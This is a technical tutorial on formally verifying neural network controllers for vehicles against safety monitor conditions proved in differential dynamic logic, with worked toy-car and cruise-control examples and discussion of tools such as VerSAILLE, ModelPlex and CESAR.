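# Checking a neural network controller against a runtime monitor condition before deployment

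## The control loop, the monitor and the question asked of the network

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the distance to the car ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and returns an action, such as an acceleration. Training suits goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as passenger comfort or energy use. But nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether every possible action is safe, and a test drive covers only the states that occur during it. A common remedy is a runtime monitor, a small program that tests each action against a formula before the machine carries it out. Any action that satisfies the formula has been proved safe. If an action fails the test, the monitor blocks it and a simpler controller takes over.

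The formula can also be checked before deployment. An engineer who has the network's weights can search for a state in which the network would break the formula. If an exhaustive search finds none, the monitor would never have anything to block, and the network can run without it. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this idea into a general method, VerSAILLE, for checking whether a system keeps its safety guarantee when a neural network replaces a control rule that has a safety proof.

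### The loop and its vocabulary

The controller reads the state and picks an action, and the physical system then evolves under that action for at most T seconds before the controller reads the state again. Control engineers call the physical system the *plant* and describe it with differential equations. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) explain the rest of the vocabulary with a car model that they call cartoonishly simplified and that is small enough to check by hand. The car sits at position p on a line. The controller sets its velocity v directly and instantly, so the plant is p′ = v. The safety requirement is p > 0, as if there were a wall at zero.

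T is an upper limit here, so the controller may run sooner and at irregular intervals. Other definitions are stricter about timing. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), for instance, samples the state at a fixed period and keeps the input constant between samples. A proof for "at most T seconds" covers that case as well as irregular intervals.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) also assumed that a controller can change velocity instantly, and applied this simplification to a real ground robot. The assumption would seem absurd for a car, but it was defensible here because the robot drives slowly relative to its braking power.

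A *control envelope* is a rule that allows a set of actions in each state, all proven safe, instead of fixing one action. For the car, the envelope allows any velocity with p + Tv > 0. This suffices for one round of the loop because after s seconds the car is at p + sv, which lies between p and p + Tv, and both ends are positive. By design, the envelope does not specify which allowed velocity is best. Hellwig and colleagues write that an envelope decouples safety from performance, so one proof covers every controller that stays inside it.

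Some envelopes are stricter than safety requires. The ground robot's envelope lets it drive only if its distance to the obstacle is at least the distance it could travel at top speed before the next control decision. If the top speed is 2 metres per second and decisions are at most 1 second apart, a robot 1 metre from the obstacle could safely move forward at half a metre per second, but the envelope only permits stopping. A network that commanded this speed would violate the envelope without causing harm. This is one reason Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as general as the proof allows.

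The *monitor condition* is the envelope rewritten as a formula over the current state and the chosen action, true only if the envelope allows that action. For the car, the condition is p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0, where a plus sign marks a value after the controller has run. The first part prevents the controller from changing the car's position directly, and the last requires it to restart the clock t that measures the T seconds. The middle part is the safety requirement. Later formulas omit the plus sign. The ModelPlex method derives such conditions from the envelope and proves them correct.

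The last component is the *invariant region*, a set of states that contains the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones, and is never left by the system while the controller obeys the envelope. For the toy car this region is p > 0, the same as the safety requirement. In a model with real braking distances, the region has to be smaller than the set of states that meet the safety requirement, because it must also exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car one metre behind a stationary truck at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

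All this boils down to one condition on the network:

p > 0 implies p + Tv > 0, where v is the network's output at p.

A *counterexample* is a state inside the region where the network's action makes the right-hand side false.

### Two small networks

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and applies an activation function f, returning f(Wx + b). In a ReLU network, f applies max(0, z) to each number z separately, so every unit either passes its number through or outputs zero. For all inputs that produce the same pattern of which units pass their number through and which output zero, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The whole network is therefore *piecewise linear*, made of flat pieces that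 meet at their edges.

The smallest interesting controller for the car has a single ReLU unit. Let T = 1, let p go up to 10, and let the network compute v = −2·ReLU(p − 1), which has two linear pieces. For p ≤ 1, the unit is off and v = 0, so p + v = p. This is positive everywhere in the region, so the piece is safe. For p > 1, v = −2(p − 1), so p + v = 2 − p. This is positive only when p < 2, so every p from 2 to 10 is a counterexample.

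If the factor is −0.8 instead of −2, the first piece is unchanged. On the second piece, p + v = 0.2p + 0.8, which is positive for every p there, so no counterexample exists and the network passes.

| Position p | Velocity, factor −2 | p + v | Velocity, factor −0.8 | p + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
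| 10 | −18 | −8 | −7.2 | 2.8 |

Both networks steer the car back towards p = 1, but they differ in overshoot. With a factor of −k, a car that starts at p > 1 and drives for the full T seconds ends at p − kT(p − 1). If kT = 1, it ends at 1. If kT is larger, it overshoots by (kT − 1)(p − 1) and hits the wall once the overshoot reaches 1. The overshoot is largest at p = 10, so on this range the network passes if and only if kT is below 10/9.

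The limit of 10 also matters because verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, prove that an expression is positive for all inputs in a bounded box. Many control problems reduce to this form, and here the expression is p + Tv. The check can stop at 10 in this example because neither network ever returns a positive velocity, so a car that starts at or below 10 stays there.

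A counterexample does not always lead to a crash. At p = 3 the first network sets v = −4, and the car reaches the wall after three quarters of a second. But if the controller runs again after half a second, when the car is at p = 1, it sets the velocity to zero and the car stops before the wall. The first network also never drives forward, so a car that starts below 2 never reaches a counterexample. If all trips were known to start below 2, one could prove a tighter envelope, 0 < p + Tv < 2 with the region 0 < p < 2, and the first network would pass that check. The failed check does show that the original proof no longer covers this network.

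A network with one ReLU unit has two linear pieces, which give two inequalities to check. The number of pieces can grow to 2^N with N units, so checking anything larger than a toy example requires an algorithm.

### Three uses of one condition

Prebet and colleagues list three ways to get a safety guarantee for a concrete controller out of the same monitor condition.

The oldest use of the monitor condition is to override the controller at runtime. VeriPhy, a tool by Bohrer and colleagues, wraps an untrusted controller in a sandbox that evaluates the condition on each proposed action. If the condition is false, the sandbox discards the action and uses a fallback controller with its own safety proof. With the first small network at p = 3, the sandbox would compute 3 − 4 = −1, reject the velocity of −4, and stop the car. A second formula, the plant monitor, checks whether successive sensor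 readings fit the differential equations and raises an alarm if they don't. The design descends from the Simplex method, which *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) describes as using a trusted monitor to decide between an untrusted controller and a trusted fallback. VeriPhy adds a chain of proofs that extends down to the machine code.

Stopping may be unnecessary, because many networks return a score or a probability for each of several actions, and the second-best may be safe. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, therefore restrict the choice instead of overriding it, an approach they call Justified Speculative Control. At each step the algorithm checks whether the last observed transition fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only among actions that satisfy the monitor condition. Otherwise the proof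 does not apply to the present situation, and the learner may pick any action. Suppose a network ranks the velocities −4, −2 and 0 in that order at p = 3. An override would stop the car, whereas the restricted choice is −2, which leaves it at p = 1 after a full second. The same restriction works during training, so the learner can explore without leaving the envelope as long as the model is accurate. The method requires at least one allowed action in every state.

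Both of these uses treat the network as a black box and act after it has chosen an action. The third use, which VerSAILLE makes possible, analyzes the network itself before deployment. A verifier searches the entire invariant region at once for a state where the network's action violates the monitor condition. If there is none, the engineer can deploy the network without a monitor on its actions.

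That also removes the need for a fallback, which matters more for an aircraft flying between two others than for a car, because the car can usually brake and the aircraft cannot stop. The runtime methods also fit badly when actions are continuous, because a network that outputs a single real number, as the toy car's does, has no second-ranked action to choose instead. A search that fails is still useful for diagnosis. Prebet and colleagues point out that it can reveal unsafe behaviour that no experiment shows, for example because of limits in the simulator. If every simulated trip started below p = 2, for instance, the simulation would not reveal the first small network's unsafe behaviour.

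Checking the network before deployment takes far more computation than monitoring it at runtime. A monitor evaluates one formula at one state, which takes almost no time but shows nothing about the infinitely many states it has not evaluated. The search before deployment must cover all of them, which takes minutes to hours for realistic networks. It also requires the network's weights and must be repeated after every retraining. A single counterexample anywhere in the region blocks the proof, whereas a runtime monitor can make even a rather bad network safe. The guarantee still assumes that the differential equations describe the plant correctly. A proof about the network cannot detect worn brakes, so the plant monitor is still needed even if the monitor on the controller's actions is dropped.

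### Why neither the network alone nor the simulated loop is enough

*Open-loop verification* proves a relation between a network's inputs and outputs without simulating the plant. It is the more mature technology, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) notes that its tools compute bounds in parallel on graphics processors and scale to large networks. However, it cannot establish on its own that a controller is safe. For example, an open-loop tool can prove that the second small network never returns a velocity below −7.2 for positions up to 10, but a velocity of −7.2 is harmless at p = 10 and would cause a crash at p = 3.

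The physics can also change while the network stays the same. If the controller runs every two seconds instead of every second, the second network has kT = 1.6, above the limit of 10/9, and every position from 8/3 upwards becomes a counterexample. An open-loop property is relevant to safety only if it accounts for the plant's behaviour, which the condition p + Tv > 0 does through the term Tv.

*Closed-loop verification* instead computes, step by step, the set of states that the network and plant can reach together. The calculation includes the physics from the start, but it covers only a fixed number of time steps. Akinwande and colleagues include that number in their definition of a safe system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) documents the yearly comparison of closed-loop tools, which ran four tools on twelve benchmarks. In its cruise control problem,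 the lead car suddenly slows down, and the tools have to determine whether a collision can happen in the following 5 seconds, a span of fifty control decisions, from starting speeds between 30 and 30.2. Other problems run for 10 or 20 seconds. Teuber and colleagues reasonably object that the safety of a cruise control system must not depend on the length of the trip.

The time limit arises because these tools can rarely compute the reachable set exactly. They enclose it in a somewhat larger set, and the next step starts from that larger set. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors compound over successive steps until a guarantee for unlimited time is impossible. Such a guarantee is still possible if the set after one step fits inside the set it started from, because the same argument then applies to every later step. This holds for the second small network,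 where positions from 1 to 10 land between 1 and 2.8 after one second and between 1 and 1.36 after two. With hundreds of ReLU units and nonlinear dynamics, the enclosure may be too loose to fit inside the starting set even where the true set would. Hellwig and colleagues build on this kind of inductive argument to certify envelopes rather than networks.

VerSAILLE instead handles the physics and the network separately. The proof about the envelope covers the physics once, for unlimited time, so the network needs only an open-loop check of a single decision. Sirman and colleagues use the same division with different tools, for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. They require the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose to stay below the safe limit. This condition is cautious because it ignores the drug that the body clears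 in the meantime. A machine-checked proof extends it to any number of doses, provided that the interval between doses is long enough for the previous one to have peaked. Like the condition for the car, it is linear in the network's output, and an ordinary open-loop verifier can handle it. Models with acceleration and braking rarely give such simple conditions.

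## Where the monitor condition and the invariant region come from

For the toy car, the monitor condition and the invariant region are simple enough to write down by inspection. If the controller sets an acceleration instead of a velocity, the car needs room to brake, and a condition that looks right can still allow a crash. VerSAILLE therefore takes both formulas from a machine-checked proof. The engineer describes the allowed actions and the physics in *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a logic for programs that mix discrete control with differential equations. The engineer then proves the description safe in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL. The invariant region is part of that proof, and ModelPlex computes the monitor condition from the envelope.

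### Programs that contain physics

A dL model is a *hybrid program*, built from seven constructs:

| Construct | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e | a := 0 |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any real number | v := ∗ |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true | ?(p + Tv > 0) |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true | p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T |
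| α ∪ β | Run either α or β | a := B ∪ a := 0 |
| α; β | Run α, then β | v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0) |
| α∗ | Run α any number of times, including zero | (ctrl; plant)∗ |

Several constructs leave open a value, a branch, a duration or a number of repetitions, so one program can describe a whole family of controllers, as an envelope must. For instance, the toy car's envelope is v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0, which picks any velocity, discards the run if the velocity fails the test, and restarts the clock. More familiar constructs are combinations of these. "If Q then α else β" becomes (?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β), where only one branch can pass its test.

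dL adds two kinds of statement about a program. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one run. A safety claim has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

or, in words, the initial conditions imply that the system is safe after any number of control and plant steps. The number of repetitions has no upper limit, so the claim covers unlimited time. It also covers the moments between two control decisions. The plant may stop at any time up to T, which makes every moment of the drive the end of some run.

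A run that fails a test does not count, so an envelope that forbids every action has no runs beyond the starting state. Its safety proof is therefore trivial and worthless. A usable envelope must allow at least one action in every state of the invariant region.

### Loop invariants

No proof can go through infinitely many runs one at a time. dL proofs use induction instead, with a formula J, the *loop invariant*, that meets three conditions:

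1. init → J (J is true at the start)
2. J → [ctrl; plant] J (one round of control and physics preserves J)
3. J → safe (J implies the safety requirement)

If J is true at the start and each round preserves it, then J is true and the system is safe after any number of rounds. The invariant region is the set of states where J is true.

Most of the difficulty comes from the preservation condition. In the toy model, the safety requirement p > 0 is itself an invariant, but with real braking distances it is too weak to be preserved. If J is too strong, it excludes states from which the system should be able to start. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, consider this the hard part of the design. In their experience, engineers are good at listing the possible actions but much worse at finding the exact conditions that make each action safe.

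Given a candidate J, KeYmaera X works through the program one construct at a time until only statements about real arithmetic remain. Much of this is automatic. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies dL to the controller of the Autoware driving software, highlights two automatic tactics, one for solving differential equations and one for eliminating quantifiers from arithmetic. When an equation has no convenient solution, the proof can often use derivatives alone, as in the cruise control example below.

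### From the envelope to a formula

A proved envelope is still a program with open choices, and neither a runtime monitor nor a network verifier can evaluate it directly. ModelPlex turns it into plain arithmetic over the old values x and the new values x⁺. (The plus sign returns here because the derivation needs both.) As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes it, the method starts from a dL formula which states that some run of the program ends with every variable x equal to x⁺. For the toy car this is

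⟨v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺)

ModelPlex then removes the program constructs with dL's proof rules. The assignment t := 0 replaces t by 0, which gives t⁺ = 0. The test becomes an "and". The free choice v := ∗ becomes "there is a v such that", and since this v has to equal v⁺, the quantifier disappears by substitution. What remains is the toy car's monitor condition:

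p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

A monitor formula F is *correct* for an envelope if the implication F → ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺) is valid, meaning true in every state. Here x stands for all the variables the controller can write, and x⁺ stands for their new values. If a correct F is true of an old and a new state, the envelope has a run from the old state to the new one. The safety proof covers every run of the envelope, so it also covers this step, whatever software or network produced it.

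The implication only has to hold in one direction, so a formula that rejects some actions the envelope allows is still correct by this definition. Even the formula "false" qualifies. In the toy derivation each step is an equivalence, so the resulting formula accepts every action the envelope allows. If an engineer later simplifies a monitor formula by making it stricter, the safety guarantee still holds, but a network can fail the check on actions that the envelope allows.

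Mitsch and Platzer (2016) designed *ModelPlex* for runtime use, where it also supplies the plant monitor. VerSAILLE needs only the formula for the controller. It treats the formula's old values as the network's inputs and the new values as the network's outputs. If the network always satisfies the formula, a theorem extends the safety guarantee to the network.

### Adaptive cruise control in full

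Teuber and colleagues illustrate all this with a car that follows another car in a single lane. The car in front drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the two, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative while it closes), and a the relative acceleration that the controller sets:

p′ = v, v′ = a

A positive a widens the gap, so a = B is full braking and a = −A is full acceleration towards the car in front. (The paper's program and monitor use inconsistent signs; the convention here is the one that fits the paper's inequalities.) The safety requirement is p > 0, and the controller runs at least every T seconds.

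The envelope always allows the car to brake fully. It also allows the car to hold its speed (a = 0) if p + Tv > v²/(2B), or to choose any a between −A and B that passes a longer test.

The quantity v²/(2B) is the braking distance. Full braking takes |v|/B seconds to bring the closing speed to zero, and the average closing speed during that time is |v|/2. The invariant region of Teuber and colleagues consists of the states with

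p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B)

so the gap is at least as long as the braking distance. One detail needs a repair. On the boundary, where the gap equals the braking distance exactly and the car is closing in, full braking ends at p = 0, which breaks p > 0. The proof therefore needs the strict inequality p > v²/(2B), from which p > 0 follows anyway. A boundary of zero width makes no difference on the road, but it does in a theorem.

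To see why the region is invariant, follow the margin m = p − v²/(2B), the gap that would be left after full braking. Its rate of change is

m′ = v − va/B = v(1 − a/B)

Under full braking a = B, so m′ = 0 and the margin stays constant. Braking can therefore never take the car out of the region, and showing this does not require solving the differential equation. For any weaker action, 1 − a/B is positive, so the margin shrinks while the gap closes and grows while it opens. The margin is smallest when the closing speed reaches zero, or at the end of the T seconds if the gap is still closing then. The longer test has one part for each case.

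The end-of-interval condition requires the gap after T seconds to exceed the braking distance at that time:

p + Tv + aT²/2 > (v + Ta)²/(2B)

The turning-point condition is

−v > Ta or v > 0 or v² < 2ap

Its alternatives correspond to the three ways a turning point can be harmless: the closing speed does not reach zero within T seconds, the gap is already opening at the start, or the gap at the turning point, p − v²/(2a), is positive.

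ModelPlex turns the choice between the three options into an "or". The monitor condition for cruise control is therefore

a = B, or
a = 0 and p + Tv > v²/(2B), or
−A ≤ a ≤ B and both the end-of-interval and the turning-point condition hold

together with the requirement that the controller leaves p and v alone.

Teuber and colleagues set A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. In metres and seconds that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far beyond any road car, but the formulas are the same for any positive values. Take a gap of p = 5 that closes at v = −25. The braking distance is 625/200 = 3.125, so the state lies inside the region with a margin of 1.875. The monitor then judges possible actions as follows:

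| Action a | Gap after 0.1 s | v after 0.1 s | Braking distance then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 2.0 | −35 | 6.125 | rejected |
| 0 | 2.5 | −25 | 3.125 | rejected |
| 20 | 2.6 | −23 | 2.645 | rejected |
| 50 | 2.75 | −20 | 2.0 | accepted |
| 100 | 3.0 | −15 | 1.125 | accepted |

The threshold is the smaller solution of a² − 600a + 12,500 = 0, about 21.6. If a network commands a lower value in this state, the state is a counterexample. Holding speed would not cause a crash by itself, since the margin lasts 0.075 seconds and a controller that ran again by then could still brake. But the model allows a delay of 0.1 seconds, and after that long no action can prevent a crash.

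The turning-point condition has no effect in this state, because the gap is still closing after 0.1 seconds under every action, but it matters at close range. Suppose p = 0.1, v = −4 and the network brakes with a = 70. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.05 and opening at 3, and the braking distance is 0.045, so the action satisfies the end-of-interval condition. But the cars have already collided, because the closing speed reached zero after 0.057 seconds, at a calculated gap of −0.014. The action fails the turning-point condition, because v² = 16 is more than 2ap = 14. Only braking harder than 80 avoids the collision.

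When the car in front can brake too, the formulas grow. In the highway model of Prebet and colleagues, the leading car may brake as hard as its brakes allow, while the following car can rely only on some weaker guaranteed deceleration b. The region requires that, if both brake in this way, the following car stops more than a car length short of the leader. The monitor then has to account for the time before braking starts. If the following car drives at speed v and accelerates at a for T seconds before it brakes, its total stopping distance increases by

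(1 + a/b)(Tv + aT²/2)

For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second with b = 5 needs 90 metres to stop. If it first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one second, it needs another 43.4 metres, because it covers 31 metres during that second and then needs 12.4 more to brake from the higher speed. The leader can also change its acceleration between two of the follower's decisions, so the loop invariant has to include the time since the follower last decided.

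### The price of a strict envelope

An engineer could have written a simpler envelope for cruise control that always allows full braking and allows other actions only if the car could accelerate at full power for T seconds and still brake in time. This envelope is safe, and its test does not depend on the chosen action. But at p = 5 and v = −25 it permits only full braking, because full acceleration would leave a gap of 2, which is less than the braking distance of 6.125. At this closing speed, it forbids a = 50 for every gap up to 9.125, although that action is safe for any gap above 4.25.

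At runtime, the simpler envelope would only make the ride uncomfortable, because the monitor would brake hard when moderate braking is enough. It is a bigger problem in a check before deployment, because a safe network that brakes at 50 in this state would fail.

The envelope of Teuber and colleagues does not have this problem. It accepts exactly the actions that keep the margin positive throughout the next T seconds, so it is as permissive as possible for its region. The region itself cannot be extended for closing gaps, because outside it even full braking comes too late. It does exclude some harmless states where the gap is opening quickly, such as p = 1 with v = 25, because v² is the same for both directions. This restricts where a trip may start but does not rule out any actions for the network, since the margin never shrinks while the gap opens.

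### Finding envelopes automatically

An engineer can take an envelope from the published literature, work it out by hand in KeYmaera X, or have a tool synthesize it. CESAR, the tool that Teuber and colleagues name for this, takes a model with blanks. The engineer supplies the physics, the safety requirement and a list of possible actions, and CESAR fills in the invariant region and a condition for each action. One of its test problems is a train that has to stop before a point e and can either accelerate at A or brake at B. CESAR finds the region e − p > v²/(2B), with the strict inequality, and allows acceleration if

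e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

which is the end-of-interval condition of the cruise control example in the train's coordinates.

Kabra and colleagues derive such formulas from a game between the controller and its environment. The largest invariant region is the set of states from which the controller has a strategy to stay safe forever, and an action is allowed if one round of it keeps the system in that region. This defines the best envelope but does not compute it, because the game contains an endless loop. CESAR first removes the loop by restricting the controller to repeating one action forever. For the train, this restriction does not shrink the region, because if constant braking cannot keep the train safe from some state, no other strategy can.

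In other problems, the controller has to change its action to stay safe. An example is a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can only drive left or down. In the horizontal arm, neither direction is safe forever, so CESAR allows the controller one switch between actions, then two, and so on until the region stops growing. With one switch, the region includes the horizontal arm, provided that the robot travels less than the corridor's width between two decisions. Otherwise it could miss the turn.

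CESAR solved all eight of its benchmark problems, in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the eight envelopes are optimal, meaning that no safe envelope has a larger region or, for the same region, allows more control actions. Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand. The other two problems, a parachute and a steered robot, are the ones whose differential equations CESAR could not solve exactly.

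CESAR attaches its conditions to a fixed list of actions and evaluates each condition before the action, so its template cannot express a test on a freely chosen number, such as the acceleration in the cruise control envelope. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its method works backwards through the program and attaches a formula to every point, describing the states from which the controller can still succeed. The method handles free choices of real numbers as well as opponents, such as a leading car that brakes without warning.

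The new tool solved five problems that CESAR and NYCS, another synthesis tool, could not solve, taking 21 to 233 seconds on each. On CESAR's own benchmarks, it was about as fast as CESAR. On 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a target between obstacles, it solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest, while NYCS solved all 25. But NYCS needs a concrete number for every parameter, while the symbolic tools return one formula for all values of T, A and B, so an engineer who fits better brakes only has to insert a new number.

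Both symbolic tools depend on built-in heuristics for finding loop invariants. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this instead: GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. The model proposes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, the model summarizes what went wrong and tries again. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks every step.

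With a budget of 24 dollars per problem, this loop proved all five of the case studies that Kabra and colleagues had chosen for their difficulty, while KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. When the model received the full list of failed attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. One of the five, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days and took the language model less than an hour.

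For synthesis, the model guesses the missing formulas and can go back to an earlier guess when a later one fails. It found verified envelopes for four of the five problems within ten dollars each, but exhausted its budget on the other, the cooling system. The 2025 tool found none. Without selective backtracking or the proof loop, the model found two.

These envelopes may not be permissive, because the user describes in ordinary language which solution the tool should find. In one problem, a forest department must keep predator and prey populations above a minimum by releasing animals at unpredictable intervals. The user asked for a strategy that brings both populations to their equilibrium, where they stop changing, and the model found a loop invariant that keeps each population between its minimum and its equilibrium value. The resulting envelope prescribes the exact number of animals to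 release, so a network would pass the check only if it output that number in every state of the region. A proved envelope like this is therefore of little use for verifying a trained controller until someone loosens it.

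## Why one check of the network covers unlimited running time

The safety proof in KeYmaera X is about the envelope, and the monitor condition judges one action in one state. The VerSAILLE theorem connects both to a concrete network. It starts from a proved envelope,

init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

with an invariant region J and a correct monitor condition F. Teuber and colleagues proved that if no input satisfies

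J and not F

once the network's output is inserted into F, then

init → [(net; plant)∗] safe

is valid, where net is a program that does exactly what the network does. The starting conditions, the physics and the safety requirement are the same as before. Only the controller has changed, and the number of repetitions still has no upper limit.

A verifier has to prove that no such input exists. The theorem only requires the verifier to be *sound*, which means that it never reports safety when a counterexample exists. A verifier that is also *complete* never reports a false counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can raise false alarms, but its proofs of safety are still valid.

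### The network as a program

Formulas of dL describe hybrid programs, and a list of weights is not a hybrid program. The claim that the loop is safe with the network in it therefore has no meaning inside the logic until someone writes the network as a program. Teuber and colleagues call this program the *nondeterministic mirror* of the network. For the second toy network, v = −0.8·ReLU(p − 1), it is

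v⁺ := ∗; ?((p > 1 and v⁺ = −0.8(p − 1)) or (p ≤ 1 and v⁺ = 0)); v := v⁺; t := 0

The program picks any number, discards the run unless that number is the network's output at p, and then sets the velocity. The final assignment restarts the clock, which the software around the network does in a real car. Although the first step allows any number, exactly one run remains from each state.

For a larger network, the test needs an extra variable for each unit. If a ReLU unit receives the sum z and returns h, its formula is (z > 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0). Joining these formulas with "and", and putting "there are values h₁, …, hₙ such that" in front, gives a formula that is true exactly when v⁺ is the network's output. The construction also requires every input to have at least one output, which is always true of a network. Without this requirement, a test could discard every run, and the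 safety claim would be true only because no runs were left, as with an envelope that forbids every action.

The dL proof only needs the mirror to exist, because any fact that a network verifier establishes about the weights is then also a fact about a hybrid program, and the dL proof can use it. Nobody has to load the mirror into KeYmaera X. The collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues checked have six layers of 45 units and more than 10,000 weights, far beyond what dL's proof rules are meant to handle.

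The full version of the theorem covers any controller that a formula can describe, not just a neural network, provided that the formula allows at least one output for every input. It therefore covers a lookup table, or a formula that allows every output within 0.01 of the network's, which leaves some room for rounding.

### The induction

The proof extends the induction for the envelope to the network. One round with the network goes as follows:

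1. The system is in a state where J is true.
2. The network returns an action. Since the verifier found no counterexample, the state and the action satisfy F.
3. Since F is correct, the envelope has a run that chooses the same action in the same state.
4. The plant is the same program in both loops, so whatever the physical system does next, it could also have done under the envelope.
5. A round of envelope and plant preserves J, so J is still true at the end of this round.

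The first round starts in J because the initial conditions imply J, and every later round starts where the previous one ended. J is therefore true after any number of rounds, and J implies the safety requirement.

With the second toy network, if the car starts at p = 10 and the controller runs every second, the car moves to 2.8, then 1.36, then 1.072. A closed-loop tool would compute this sequence, but the induction only requires p + v to be positive at each position. For this network, p + v equals 0.2p + 0.8, which is positive for every p above 1. If the controller runs at irregular intervals, the car passes through other positions, and the same inequality covers them.

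Only step 2 uses the network's weights, and only step 5 uses the differential equations, so the dL proof remains valid when an engineer retrains the network.

### Refinement

Steps 2 to 4 show that the network *refines* the envelope inside the region. A program α refines a program β, written α ≤ β, if β can reach every state that α can reach from the current state. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) uses an extension of dL with such formulas, which let one prove a property of an abstract system and transfer it to a concrete one. In the same logic, *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) defines two programs as equivalent if each refines the other.

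Refinement transfers claims about every run, such as safety, but not claims that some run reaches a goal. The toy envelope allows positive velocities, so it has runs from p = 5 to p = 20, but the second network never drives forward. A network that returns v = 0 in every state also passes the check, because p + 0 is positive throughout the region. Passing the check therefore does not show whether the car will ever reach a goal.

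Prebet and colleagues used refinement a second time to fit the highway envelope to the form of their network's output. The envelope chooses an acceleration, but the network returns three scores, and the highest score determines whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. They wrote a second envelope that picks three arbitrary scores, translates the highest into an acceleration, and applies the original safety tests. They then proved that the second envelope refines the first.

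The old model never changes the three scores, so the new model reaches states that the old one cannot. The proved statement therefore adds three assignments before the old model that give the scores arbitrary values. KeYmaera X took about 4 seconds to check the refinement between the two controllers, 3 seconds for the refinement between the complete models, and just over 1 second for the safety of the new model. It spent time on arithmetic only in the first proof.

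### Which states the check has to include

J comes from a loop that contains the envelope, but it is also the right region for the network's loop. As long as the network satisfies F, each of its runs is also a run of the envelope, so it cannot leave J, because the envelope cannot. The argument for each round relies only on earlier rounds, so it is not circular.

This avoids the hardest part of a direct proof, which is finding an invariant for the network's own loop. Some researchers train a second network to represent such an invariant as a *barrier certificate*, a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. Teuber and colleagues found that, for continuous-time systems, this approach had produced verified results only for single-layer linear controllers.

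The region may also be smaller than J. The theorem holds for any formula that is true in every state the envelope's loop can reach from the initial conditions. The region must include all of these states, even those the network avoids. For example, even if every trip with the first toy network starts below p = 2, an engineer cannot drop the positions above 2 from the original check, because the original envelope can reach them. Dropping them would require the tighter envelope from the first section or a separate proof about the network.

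Dropping J and requiring F in every state would be too strict. At p = −1 the toy car is already inside the wall, and with T = 1 the condition p + v > 0 requires a velocity above 1. The second network returns 0 at that position, so it would fail the check, even though it never drives the car there from a permitted start.

In the cruise control example, an unrestricted check would be even stricter. Outside the region, while the gap is closing, the monitor condition accepts only a = B. For example, at p = 3 and v = −25, the car needs a distance of 3.125 to brake, so it will crash whatever the network does. The unrestricted check would still reject every network that does not output exactly 100 in this state.

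### When a failed check is a false alarm

As the toy car example showed, a safe network can fail the check. How often this happens depends on the safety proof the engineer starts from.

In the cruise control example, the network passes the check if and only if its loop is safe in the model. Teuber and colleagues use the invariant region itself as the initial condition, so a trip may begin at any counterexample. If the envelope rejects an action that the car can physically carry out, that action could use up the whole margin before the next decision, and then not even full braking would prevent a crash. Every such counterexample is therefore the start of some run that ends in a crash.

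Real trips are less demanding than the model, which allows every starting state in the region and the longest possible delay. The highway model also allows the car in front to brake as hard as it can at any moment. Prebet and colleagues checked their first highway network with NCubeV, the verifier that Teuber and colleagues built for such checks, and found 14,917 regions of inputs with counterexamples. They then started simulations from a representative input of each region. They saw 538 crashes with the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. Most counterexamples did not lead to a crash in either setting, but the emergency stop, which the model allows, raised the number of crashes almost sevenfold.

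### Runs that leave the checked range

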